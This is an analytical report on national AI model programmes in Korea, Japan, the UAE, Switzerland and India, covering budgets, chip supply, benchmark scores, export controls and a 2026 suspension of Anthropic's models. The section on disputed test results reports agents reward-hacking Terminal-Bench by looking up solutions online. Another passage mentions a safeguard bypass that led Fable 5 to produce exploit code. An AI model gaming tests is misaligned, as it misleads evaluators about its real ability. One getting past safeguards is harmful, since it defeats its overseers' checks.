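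Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028, according to *Последний шанс Японии* (2026). Noetra wants a first reasoning model within fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, so it will have to train that model on other chips.

The chip budget for Korea's frontier programme works out at about $290,000 per chip, while estimated rack prices imply $70,000 to $97,000. The Korean figure probably includes buildings, networking and running costs, or allows for higher prices.

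| Programme | Public money | Chips | Parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Falcon-180B | Unpublished | Up to 4,096 A100s, rented (2023) | 180 billion | Weights, September 2023 |
| South Korea, contest | About 200 billion won ($136 million) initially (2025) | About 768 B200s per team, then 1,000 (2026) | A.X K2: 688 billion; K-EXAONE 2.0: 750 billion | K-EXAONE 2.0 weights, July 2026 |
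| South Korea, frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed for 2027 | 10,000 Vera Rubin-class, planned | Unknown | Not started |
| Switzerland, Apertus | Separate budget unknown | Up to 4,096 GH200s, publicly owned (2025) | 8 billion and 70 billion | Fully open, September 2025 |
| India, Sarvam | 40 percent off chip time; total unknown | 4,096 H100s allotted (2025) | 30 billion and 105 billion | Weights, March 2026 |
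| India, Param2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 17 billion | Shown February 2026 |
| Kazakhstan, AlemLLM | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Japan, Noetra | ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) initially (2026) | 27,500 Rubins, planned | Trillion-parameter models planned | First model due by March 2027 |

### Which inputs can replace others

Money and chips are the easiest to exchange for each other. A state can rent chips, as the UAE did, subsidise someone else's rent, or give researchers time on a supercomputer it already owns. Switzerland shows that a project can succeed with a small cash budget if the state has already bought the hardware for other reasons. But exchanging money for chips requires American permission and takes time. Even with Japan's billions, Noetra won't have its own working data centre before June 2028.

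More chips do not make up for a weaker team. Korea's second round is the closest thing to an experiment on this. Four teams had similar support and about six months each, yet their scores ranged from 31 to 47. LG's model had 750 billion parameters and came last on the index. Motif, which came first, had planned a model in the 300-billion-parameter class, according to DigitalToday. The comparison is imperfect because the companies had different resources of their own, and some may have tuned their models to the index more than others.

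LG then raised the model's score on an office automation test from 16.9 to 74.6 with eight weeks of further training. LG measured the scores itself, and the gain may partly reflect practice on similar tasks. It still suggests that much of the model's original weakness came from how LG had trained it rather than from its size.

A state can bring in researchers from abroad, but their knowledge may leave with them. Kazakhstan relied on 01.AI, and the UAE lost the two people who had written Falcon's training software. The Swiss team worked inside universities that train new engineers every year, and Korea already had several companies that built models. By January 2026, Epoch AI's list of notable models included eight from South Korea, 43 from the United States and 30 from China.

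Data is only partly replaceable. Anyone can download and clean English web text, but most other languages have much less good text. Kim Hyun-woo, who heads a joint laboratory of Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, says that Korean collections often rely on translations and that AI-generated Korean can sound unnatural (UA.News' *Nvidia i KAIST planują udostępnić 1 mln koreańskojęzycznych próbek dla AI*). His laboratory plans to publish a million Korean training samples in 2027 but does not expect them to close the gap with English. Korea's frontier budget allows about $600 for every million tokens of new data, and a million tokens is roughly the length of eight to ten novels. That rate may be enough for expert-written material, but a 15-trillion-token training set would cost about $9 billion, more than twice the whole programme's budget.

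Electricity has hardly mattered so far. At 700 watts per chip, the chips that trained Apertus 70B would have used 4 to 6 gigawatt-hours, which costs about half a million dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Noetra's site is designed for 140 megawatts. Running it at full power for a year would take 1.2 terawatt-hours and cost about $120 million at that price. A state has to plan its power supply if it builds a site like Noetra's, but not if it only trains an Apertus-sized model once.

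Model developers need buyers. Korea set aside 250 billion won for a public chatbot based on Korean models, which is more than the initial budget for building the models. The money is enough to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and serve ten million users a day. Sarvam has to win its own customers, and *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes its market as crowded with global companies. Noetra's backers include manufacturers that could use its models themselves. The UAE could pay for Falcon whether or not anybody adopted it, but poorer states would find that harder to justify.

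### Whether the money is wasted

Critics of these programmes say that foundation models are becoming a commodity, and that by the time a country has trained one, the leading companies will have moved on to systems that use tools, remember past work and act on their own. They conclude that a government should spend its money on applications, since it can download a better foreign model for free. Yoo takes this argument seriously but replies that applications built on a foreign model remain subject to its owner's licence and priorities, while a domestic model preserves a country's options.

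Korea's contest supports some of the criticism. The ministry wanted a model close to the world's best and one that Korean industry would use, and it scored both together. As a result, it eliminated the team with the best benchmark result while still trying to catch up on benchmarks. Many people in the industry called the contest a failure, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung answered that a year earlier the country had been short of chips and few of its companies were trying to build models. The contest may have changed that, but LG, Naver, SK Telecom and Upstage had all trained models before it began, so some of the progress would probably have happened anyway.

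Running the contest and the frontier programme together could waste more. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has warned against paying twice for the same datasets. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University points out that users may prefer the frontier programme's model if that programme succeeds (The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026)).

The criticism is strongest against projects that try to match the frontier, because the best models keep improving and each attempt costs more. It is weaker against a project like Apertus. Its final training run used chip time worth less than $20 million, and the project gave Switzerland a team that could train another model if foreign suppliers stopped publishing theirs. A state that wants to keep that ability has to pay the team between models, but it doesn't need 10,000 new chips.

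## How capable the new entrants' models are

Developers often call their models "competitive", but they may mean competitive with the frontier, with the best open-weight models, or only with open models of a similar size. MBZUAI's flagship K2 Horizon scored 31 on one version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. That was well above the median of 18 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, but well below the two leading closed models, which scored 53.

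A government with few chips should compare models of the same size. One that only wants the best model it can download should look at the open-weight leaders, which are as free to download as a domestic model.

### Falcon on Epoch AI's scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B* compares three Falcon models with one of Meta's.

| Model | Released | Score | Rank among 257 models |
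|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 104 | 235 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 112 | 221 |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 110 | 225 |
| Llama 3 (probably 8B) | April 2024 | 116 | 213 |
| Best model on the index | | 167 | 1 |

Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes on the same day, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table almost certainly shows the 8B model, because the score listed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is 69 percent. Meta had reported about 68 percent for the 8B model and 82 percent for the 70B.

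Falcon-180B was well behind the frontier even when it was released. GPT-4, released six months earlier, scores 126 on the same index, 14 points more than Falcon-180B. For comparison, TII gained only eight points between Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B, which used 16 times as much training compute.

Smaller models then caught up with Falcon-180B within months. Falcon 2 11B came within two points of it with about a tenth of the compute, and Llama 3 8B passed it with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama's four-point lead on the index is not very reliable, though. Falcon-180B did better on both of the tests that Epoch AI lists for the two models, scoring 71 percent against 69 on MMLU and 87 against 76 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Llama's lead must come from other tests.

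### Why K2 Horizon has scores of 47, 31 and 18

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has published three different scores for the same K2 Horizon model. It announced a score of 47 on 3 September 2026, the day of the release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Its page on the model later gave 31, and by mid-November its *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten* gave 18. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests.

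The 47 belongs to version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis used from August into September. IFM published K2 Horizon's results on each of that version's tests, so the total can be checked. The index gave 34 percent of the weight to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, 24 percent to coding, 24 percent to scientific reasoning and 18 percent to general tests. K2 Horizon averaged 40.5, 56.5, 42.6 and 52.2 in these categories, which gives

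0.34 × 40.5 + 0.24 × 56.5 + 0.24 × 42.6 + 0.18 × 52.2 ≈ 47.

This calculation assumes that the tests within each of the first three categories counted equally. It converts the one Elo rating among them (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons) with Artificial Analysis' formula, (Elo − 500) / 2000. The same method reproduces the published totals for two Chinese models, 44 for MiniMax-M3 and 51 for GLM-5.2. IFM's own results for K2 Horizon are therefore consistent with the outside score.

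The tests listed beside the score of 31 show that it comes from version 4.3, which came out later in September. By then, Artificial Analysis had removed two of K2 Horizon's best tests, which together had supplied about 15 of its 47 points. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which the model carries out tasks through a computer's command line, with a harder edition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the harder edition with only 59.1 percent (Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3). Version 5.0 followed in October, removing four more tests and adding harder ones in coding and science.

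Scores are comparable only within a column of this table:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon (UAE) | 47 | 31 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | – | – | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | – | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 62 or more | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (closed) | 62 | 48 | – |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 57 | 42 or more | – |
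| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | – | – | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | – | 42 or more | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 53 | 36 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | – | – | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (China) | 52 | – | 20 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | – | – | 26 |

Two of the columns mix scores from neighbouring versions. Kimi K3's score of 57, from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, dates from July and uses version 4.1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1.1, no model gained more than 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. The closed models' scores in the last column come from Google DeepMind and use version 5.0. Version 5.0.1 changed only the grading of a physics test that counts for 10 percent of the total score.

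K2 Horizon is far from the frontier in every version and also trails the best Chinese open-weight models. The latest version scores less than a third as high as Gemini 4 Carbon and about two-fifths as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral Large 4, from a private French company, scores eight points higher than K2 Horizon and is nearly three times as large, with 1.1 trillion parameters.

Open-weight models generally lost more points than closed ones in the move to version 5.0. Claude Fable 5.1 lost four points and GPT-6 Astra gained four, while K2 Horizon lost 13 and GLM-5.3 at least ten. Developers of open models may have trained them towards the older tests, or the new tests may require long chains of correct steps, where a small weakness at each step adds up. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the newer scores are probably the better guide to capability, because developers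 have had less time to prepare for the tests. Even so, a model that scores 18 isn't necessarily a third as capable as one that scores 54.

Motif 3, South Korea's best contest entry, scored 47 in August on version 4.1 or 4.1.1, which put it roughly level with the UAE's K2 Horizon. LG's 31 comes from the same August evaluation, so it can't be compared with K2 Horizon's 31 on version 4.3.

MBZUAI's models have also improved quickly. K2-V2, released in December 2025, scores 10 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2*. Nine months later, K2 Horizon had three times that score, although pre-training the flagship took only about 40 percent as much compute. Most of the gain must have come from better data, design and post-training.

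### Compared with models of a similar size

MiniMax-M3 is the closest match to K2 Horizon in IFM's table. It has 428 billion parameters and, like K2 Horizon, uses 23 billion per token. K2 Horizon did better on 10 of the 18 measures. It was well ahead at using software tools, scoring 34 percent against 15 on a banking test, but behind on science questions and web research. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in mid-June MiniMax-M3 had shared first place among open-weight models with an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a score of 44.

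K2 Horizon is also fast, at 119 tokens a second compared with a median of 75 for large open models. IFM offers free access to it, which a commercial developer would struggle to do for long.

Newer Chinese models of similar or smaller size score higher than K2 Horizon. GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, scored 42 on version 4.3, 11 points more than K2 Horizon. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August, and Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, called it "truly astonishing". It does about as much computation per token as K2 Horizon but has a fourteenth of the parameters to store. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit easily on a single GPU. On version 5.0.1 its lead over K2 Horizon is only two points, so the older tests probably overstated its advantage.

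IFM's smaller models do worse by this standard. In IFM's own *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, the dense 32B model trails Qwen3.8 27B on every test:

| Test | K2 Horizon 32B | Qwen3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks with tools | 22.5 | 48.0 | 23.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 36.6 | 79.8 | 51.7 |
| Scientific coding | 30.2 | 44.7 | 43.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 22.8 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
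| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Research-level physics | 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The relative gap is smallest on GPQA Diamond, which mostly tests knowledge and reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, where the model has to act, Qwen3.8 27B scored more than twice as high as the IFM model. IFM labels that model "Stage1", so it may not have finished post-training. The flagship, which had full post-training, scored 70.2 on the same test.

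IFM also claims that the flagship is "competitive with closed frontier models". The closed models in its table are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the two from OpenAI are not the strongest in their series. On version 4.3, K2 Horizon scored 31, below Luna at 38, Terra at 42 and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at 47. The claim is true of some individual tests, such as the banking tasks, where K2 Horizon beat Luna and Terra, but "frontier" is the wrong word for the comparison.

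K2 Horizon is clearly better than OpenAI's cheaper models in one respect. It more often declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures this along with how often a model is right. K2 Horizon answered only 23 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 43 percent for Luna, but it gave wrong answers to about 19 percent of all questions, compared with about 53 percent for Luna. A public service might well prefer a model that gives fewer wrong answers, even if it also gives fewer correct ones.

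### How long after the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This average counts only the best open model at each point in time, so the new entrants' weaker models don't affect it.

The companies setting those records are Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists the leaders on a separate measure, the Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all of the company's tests. In November the twelve entries came from nine developers, all in China. Neither K2 Horizon nor Mistral Large 4 was among them. The four-month lag therefore shows how good a model a small state can download, but it is very weak evidence of what that state could build itself.

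The UAE's own lag can be estimated with a method from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. For a model released on date D with score S,

lag = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S on the same index. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 and had a lag of 3.4 months, because GPT-5.4 had reached 51 that much earlier. The data are from 17 June 2026, so GPT-5.4 must have been out by about 5 March.

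K2 Horizon came out on 3 September with a score of 47. GPT-5.4 had passed that score about six months earlier, so K2 Horizon was at least six months behind closed models. The gap could be longer, since an older closed model may have scored between 47 and 51. K2 Horizon was also about eleven weeks behind the leading Chinese open-weight models, because GLM-5.2 had passed 47 by mid-June.

The six-month lag is shorter than the difference in training compute would suggest. If GPT-5.4 took about as much compute as Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, K2 Horizon's flagship used roughly a thirtieth as much. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, closing that gap would take nearly two years. K2 Horizon's developers probably made up much of the difference by drawing on others' work, through published designs and synthetic training text.

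But six months may be too favourable an estimate. It rests on the older tests, on which open models did relatively well. It also compares K2 Horizon with the first closed model to reach the same score. The best closed models already scored 62 or more when K2 Horizon came out, and the lag doesn't measure how long MBZUAI will take to reach that level. A developer that releases a flagship every nine months also relies on an ageing model between releases. By early December, the UAE's K2 Horizon was equivalent to a closed model released at least nine months earlier.

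### Disputed test results

The first K2 Think, the reasoning model that MBZUAI built on Qwen, shows how much a score can depend on the evaluation. In September 2025, MBZUAI claimed that the 32-billion-parameter model rivalled far larger ones, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich found that about half the problems in one hard mathematics test were also in K2 Think's training data. They also objected that K2 Think's system picked the best of three answers, with help from another model, while its rivals answered once, and that MBZUAI had not run some of those rivals at their best settings.

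The most serious of these criticisms is that the test problems overlap with the training data. A model trained on a problem may reproduce a memorised solution, so its score on that test is poor evidence of reasoning. MBZUAI's researchers assembled one of the main training sets and could have checked it against the tests.

Choosing among three answers had a smaller effect. By MBZUAI's figures, this selection and the extra planning together gained K2 Think about one more correct answer out of 30 on each AIME test. That is enough to change a close ranking but not to make a weak model strong. K2 Think was probably a good model for its size that MBZUAI oversold.

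A different problem with tests of agents is that the model may find a way to pass without doing the task. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* calls this reward hacking, and the most common form is looking up the solution online. After finding several cases on the version 2.0 leaderboard, the maintainers began to require a full record of every successful attempt and to score reward-hacked passes as zero.

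K2 Horizon scored 70.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of its best results. False passes on the test would not change the model's overall standing much. Terminal-Bench made up about 12 percent of the index at the time, so if one in ten of K2 Horizon's passes were invalid, its total would fall by less than a point. False passes would do more to weaken IFM's claim of strength in agentic work.

IFM ran two other software tests without internet access, so the models could not look up answers online. K2 Horizon beat MiniMax-M3, a similar Chinese model, on one test by 48.4 percent to 42.3 and narrowly lost on the other by 42.6 percent to 43.8. Its coding ability therefore seems real, though not clearly better than MiniMax-M3's.

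### Where local models have an advantage

The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, so it is a poor measure of how well a model serves speakers of other languages. Artificial Analysis runs a separate multilingual test that includes Arabic, Hindi and Burmese, but it consists of about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. A model can do well on those even if it can't follow a regional dialect or write a natural letter.

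TII's strongest recent results are in Arabic. In its announcement of Falcon-H1 Arabic, TII (2026) gave these averages on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard:

| Falcon-H1 Arabic | Average score | Models it beat, according to TII |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.9% | Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini (4B), by about 10 points |
| 7B | 71.5% | Qatar's Fanar 9B and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B |
| 34B | 75.4% | Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B |

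The 34B model beat two general models about twice its size. The 7B version scored only four points below the 34B and is small enough for an ordinary office server with one GPU. This helps a ministry or hospital that wants to keep Arabic documents on its own machines.

TII chose the comparisons, and both large models were more than a year old when it announced the result in January 2026. The evidence doesn't establish TII's claim that Falcon-H1 Arabic is the leading Arabic model available, because the scores it gave include no closed frontier model and no newer Qwen. The result supports the narrower claim that training on good Arabic data can make up for having about half as many parameters.

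The advantage should be largest in languages with little text online and few customers for foreign companies. Singapore's SEA-LION v4.8, for example, made large gains in Burmese and Tamil at low cost. Standard Arabic is a harder market because it has hundreds of millions of readers and every large developer already trains on it. TII may have a better opportunity in the dialects, and it reports good results for Falcon-H1 Arabic on AraDice, a test of dialect comprehension.

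## What these states still depend on

A state that has a model's weights can keep using them whatever happens abroad, as long as it has working chips, electricity and people who can run the system. Most new entrants buy their chips from an American company, and many also rely on foreign cloud operators and researchers. Chips already in the country would work for years after an embargo, but the provider of a closed model can cut off access the same day. Foreign base models are a smaller worry, since nobody can recall published weights.

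### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips these states use, and US export law covers them even though a Taiwanese company makes them. Washington can stop new deliveries by refusing or suspending a licence. In 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Japan's Noetra will face the same risk because its planned data centre depends on Nvidia chips.

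The UAE gave up Chinese technology to get American chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the country's main AI company. G42 had used Huawei equipment, and US officials feared that American technology would reach China through it. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, under terms the US government helped shape.

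During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a larger deal for a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

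The agreement envisaged sales of up to 500,000 advanced chips, but each export still needed a licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, the first licences went to American companies with data centres in the UAE, and none covered sales to G42. In September 2025, Microsoft obtained licences for Nvidia chips, including the new GB300, equivalent to more than 60,000 of the much slower A100. Fortune (2025) reported this figure as the number of chips, but the actual number is smaller.

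G42 got its own approval on 19 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both companies must meet security and reporting requirements, and the department monitors their compliance. G42 says it will run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of rules it wrote to match American standards (MEA Tech Watch, *G42 Secures US Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived and that more would follow in the coming months (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*).

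Even G42's full 35,000 chips would fill only part of the campus. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a 72-chip GB300 server uses about 140 kilowatts, according to Stephen Nellis of Reuters. At that rate, the chips would need about 68 megawatts before cooling, about a third of the 200 megawatts due to open first at Stargate UAE.

For training, though, 35,000 chips is a lot. If G42 received all of them and ran them at 30 percent of a B200's maximum speed, it could repeat the pre-training of the K2 Horizon flagship in about a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for frontier models, would take seven weeks. The UAE could therefore keep training models under an embargo imposed after delivery, but its computing capacity would stay fixed while the leaders' training compute kept growing, recently about fivefold a year. Nvidia says its chips have no remote kill switch, so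 it would be harder for Washington to disable delivered chips than to withhold new ones.

Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced chips in case supplies stop. This would be expensive because, if performance per dollar keeps improving by the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI estimates, a chip stored for two years will offer less than half the performance per dollar of a new one.

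Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for middle powers: aligning with one superpower, specialising, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. The UAE has chosen alignment. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia has hedged more. Huawei's cloud business still supports government work there, according to Chatham House, yet Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip allocation as the UAE's G42.

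### Computing in the UAE and computing it controls

The 5-gigawatt figure covers computing capacity that will be located in the UAE. The country controls only the chips on which an Emirati institution can decide what runs, and those provide much less computing.

| Computing in the UAE | Operator | Can an Emirati institution decide what runs on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres | Amazon, Microsoft | Only as a paying customer |
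| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle (G42 is the builder) | Only as far as the two operators agree |
| Other chips G42 buys under its own licence | G42 | Yes, within the American conditions |

The last two rows may overlap. MEA Tech Watch links G42's licence directly to Stargate UAE, so some of the 35,000 chips may end up running OpenAI's models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. That would be valuable, but would also make more of the government dependent on American companies.

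A cloud operator can close an account in a day, by its own choice or on a government's orders. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. A state in the same position would keep any weights and data it had copied elsewhere, but moving the applications built around them could take months. A developer halfway through a training run would have to find thousands of other chips and resume from the last saved copy of the model.

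Publishing the weights offers some protection against losing a host. Middle East AI News lists Compass, Cerebras, Amazon and Nebius among the companies that offer K2 Horizon as a service. If Amazon withdrew, customers could move to another host without asking MBZUAI or Washington for a new copy of the model.

States that rely on American operators also face a legal risk, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Keeping a ministry's files in Abu Dhabi does not remove this risk if an American company runs the servers. Chatham House reports that the risk worries even close allies, and a Canadian government paper warned about it in November 2025.

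### Software

Nvidia's chips run on its own software, CUDA, and developers write most AI programs with it in mind. Nvidia could stop providing updates immediately. Installed versions would still work but would become less secure as people discovered new flaws. Open-source programs for serving models, such as vLLM and SGLang, are safer in this respect because anyone can keep a copy and repair it.

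Software becomes a bigger problem if a state has to switch to another maker's chips. SGLang's instructions in *K2-Horizon* cover only Nvidia's H200 and use FlashAttention-3, a routine written for that generation of Nvidia hardware. The model can also be hard to divide among chips. In the compressed version of the flagship, each specialised sub-network divides into 14 blocks, which four or eight chips cannot share equally, so IFM tells users to place whole sub-networks on different chips. A team moving K2 Horizon to chips from AMD or Huawei would not have to retrain the model, but it would have to solve many problems of this kind, probably over weeks or months.

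### Electricity and attacks

The UAE generates its own electricity, so no foreign supplier can simply switch it off. But running the full five-gigawatt campus for a year would take 44 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of the roughly 160 terawatt-hours the country generates annually. An enemy could also bomb the power stations and transmission lines that supply it.

In early 2026, after US and Israeli air strikes on its territory, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), Amazon said drones had hit the two Emirati sites directly, damaging their structures and disrupting their power. Six months later, The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in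 the region were still disrupted.

Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in April with a video that included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Khazna Data Centers, which is building the campus and has an interest in reassuring customers, said in August that construction had continued without delivery delays and that its existing data centres had stayed online. It also said that two 100-megawatt buildings were already enclosed and that it would hand over capacity before the end of the year.

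The attacks seem to have changed the plan. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising it, and four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Spreading the chips out suits inference, because each copy of a model runs independently and the others keep running if one site is hit. It is worse for training a large model, because training needs fast links between the chips.

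A state can also make much smaller preparations for an attack. One eight-chip server can run the K2 Horizon flagship and draws around 10 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. That would keep the model available to a few hundred officials, but not to the public.

### Foreign researchers

A researcher can resign with a few weeks' notice, and a government can order its citizens to stop work even faster. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and several equipment companies withdrew their American staff within days. No such rule applies to Emirati AI projects, but American law governs what staff at IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory may share with colleagues abroad. The Iranian attacks may also have made it harder to recruit people to Abu Dhabi.

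If these people left, the finished models would be unaffected, and the main harm would be to the next model. K2 is in a better position than Falcon was when the developers of its training software left, because MBZUAI has published its training framework and the logs of its runs. A new team could read how the old one worked, but it would still need people who can solve problems the logs do not cover. MBZUAI's national mandate also includes training 80,000 federal employees as experts in AI agents. That should help ministries use AI, but far fewer people can train a large model.

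### The June 2026 suspension

The new entrants' own models are well behind the frontier, so governments and companies in these countries also want access to the best closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand the group to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments corporation. In Singapore a minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would get early access to every frontier model.

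Anthropic then released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

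Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It complied but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces the directive to an export category from the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but Anthropic's statements do not name the legal provision.

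The details became public when the controls ended. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

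Anthropic also promised US officials expanded early access to its most capable models for testing before release, and advance copies of its threat reports. Foreign governments got no comparable guarantee of continued access.

The European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (CNA, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). At the G7 summit on 17 June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", according to a report republished by the Grenada Chronicle. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The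 Decoder reported that European experts called the shutdown a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. He is probably right about the motive, since the stated concern was a flaw in the safeguards and Americans lost access too. But a hospital or ministry that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, the next order could cut off only foreigners. Washington would find such an order easier to issue because American customers would not complain.

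Users who lost access still had alternatives for ordinary work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. A state with its own chips could have kept an open-weight model like Kimi running throughout the suspension. But such a state would have had no substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

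### How many chips a national fallback needs

Suppose a state wants to run its own model for one million people a day in case it loses access to the closed ones. The model is the size of the K2 Horizon flagship. The number of chips depends mostly on how much people use it and how long the answers are, so the following figures are assumptions:

- Each user sends five messages a day, averaging 1,000 tokens, and gets answers of 1,000 tokens. That is 10,000 tokens per user.
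- Demand at the busiest time is three times the daily average.
- Each Nvidia H200 processes 600 tokens a second, counting both questions and answers.

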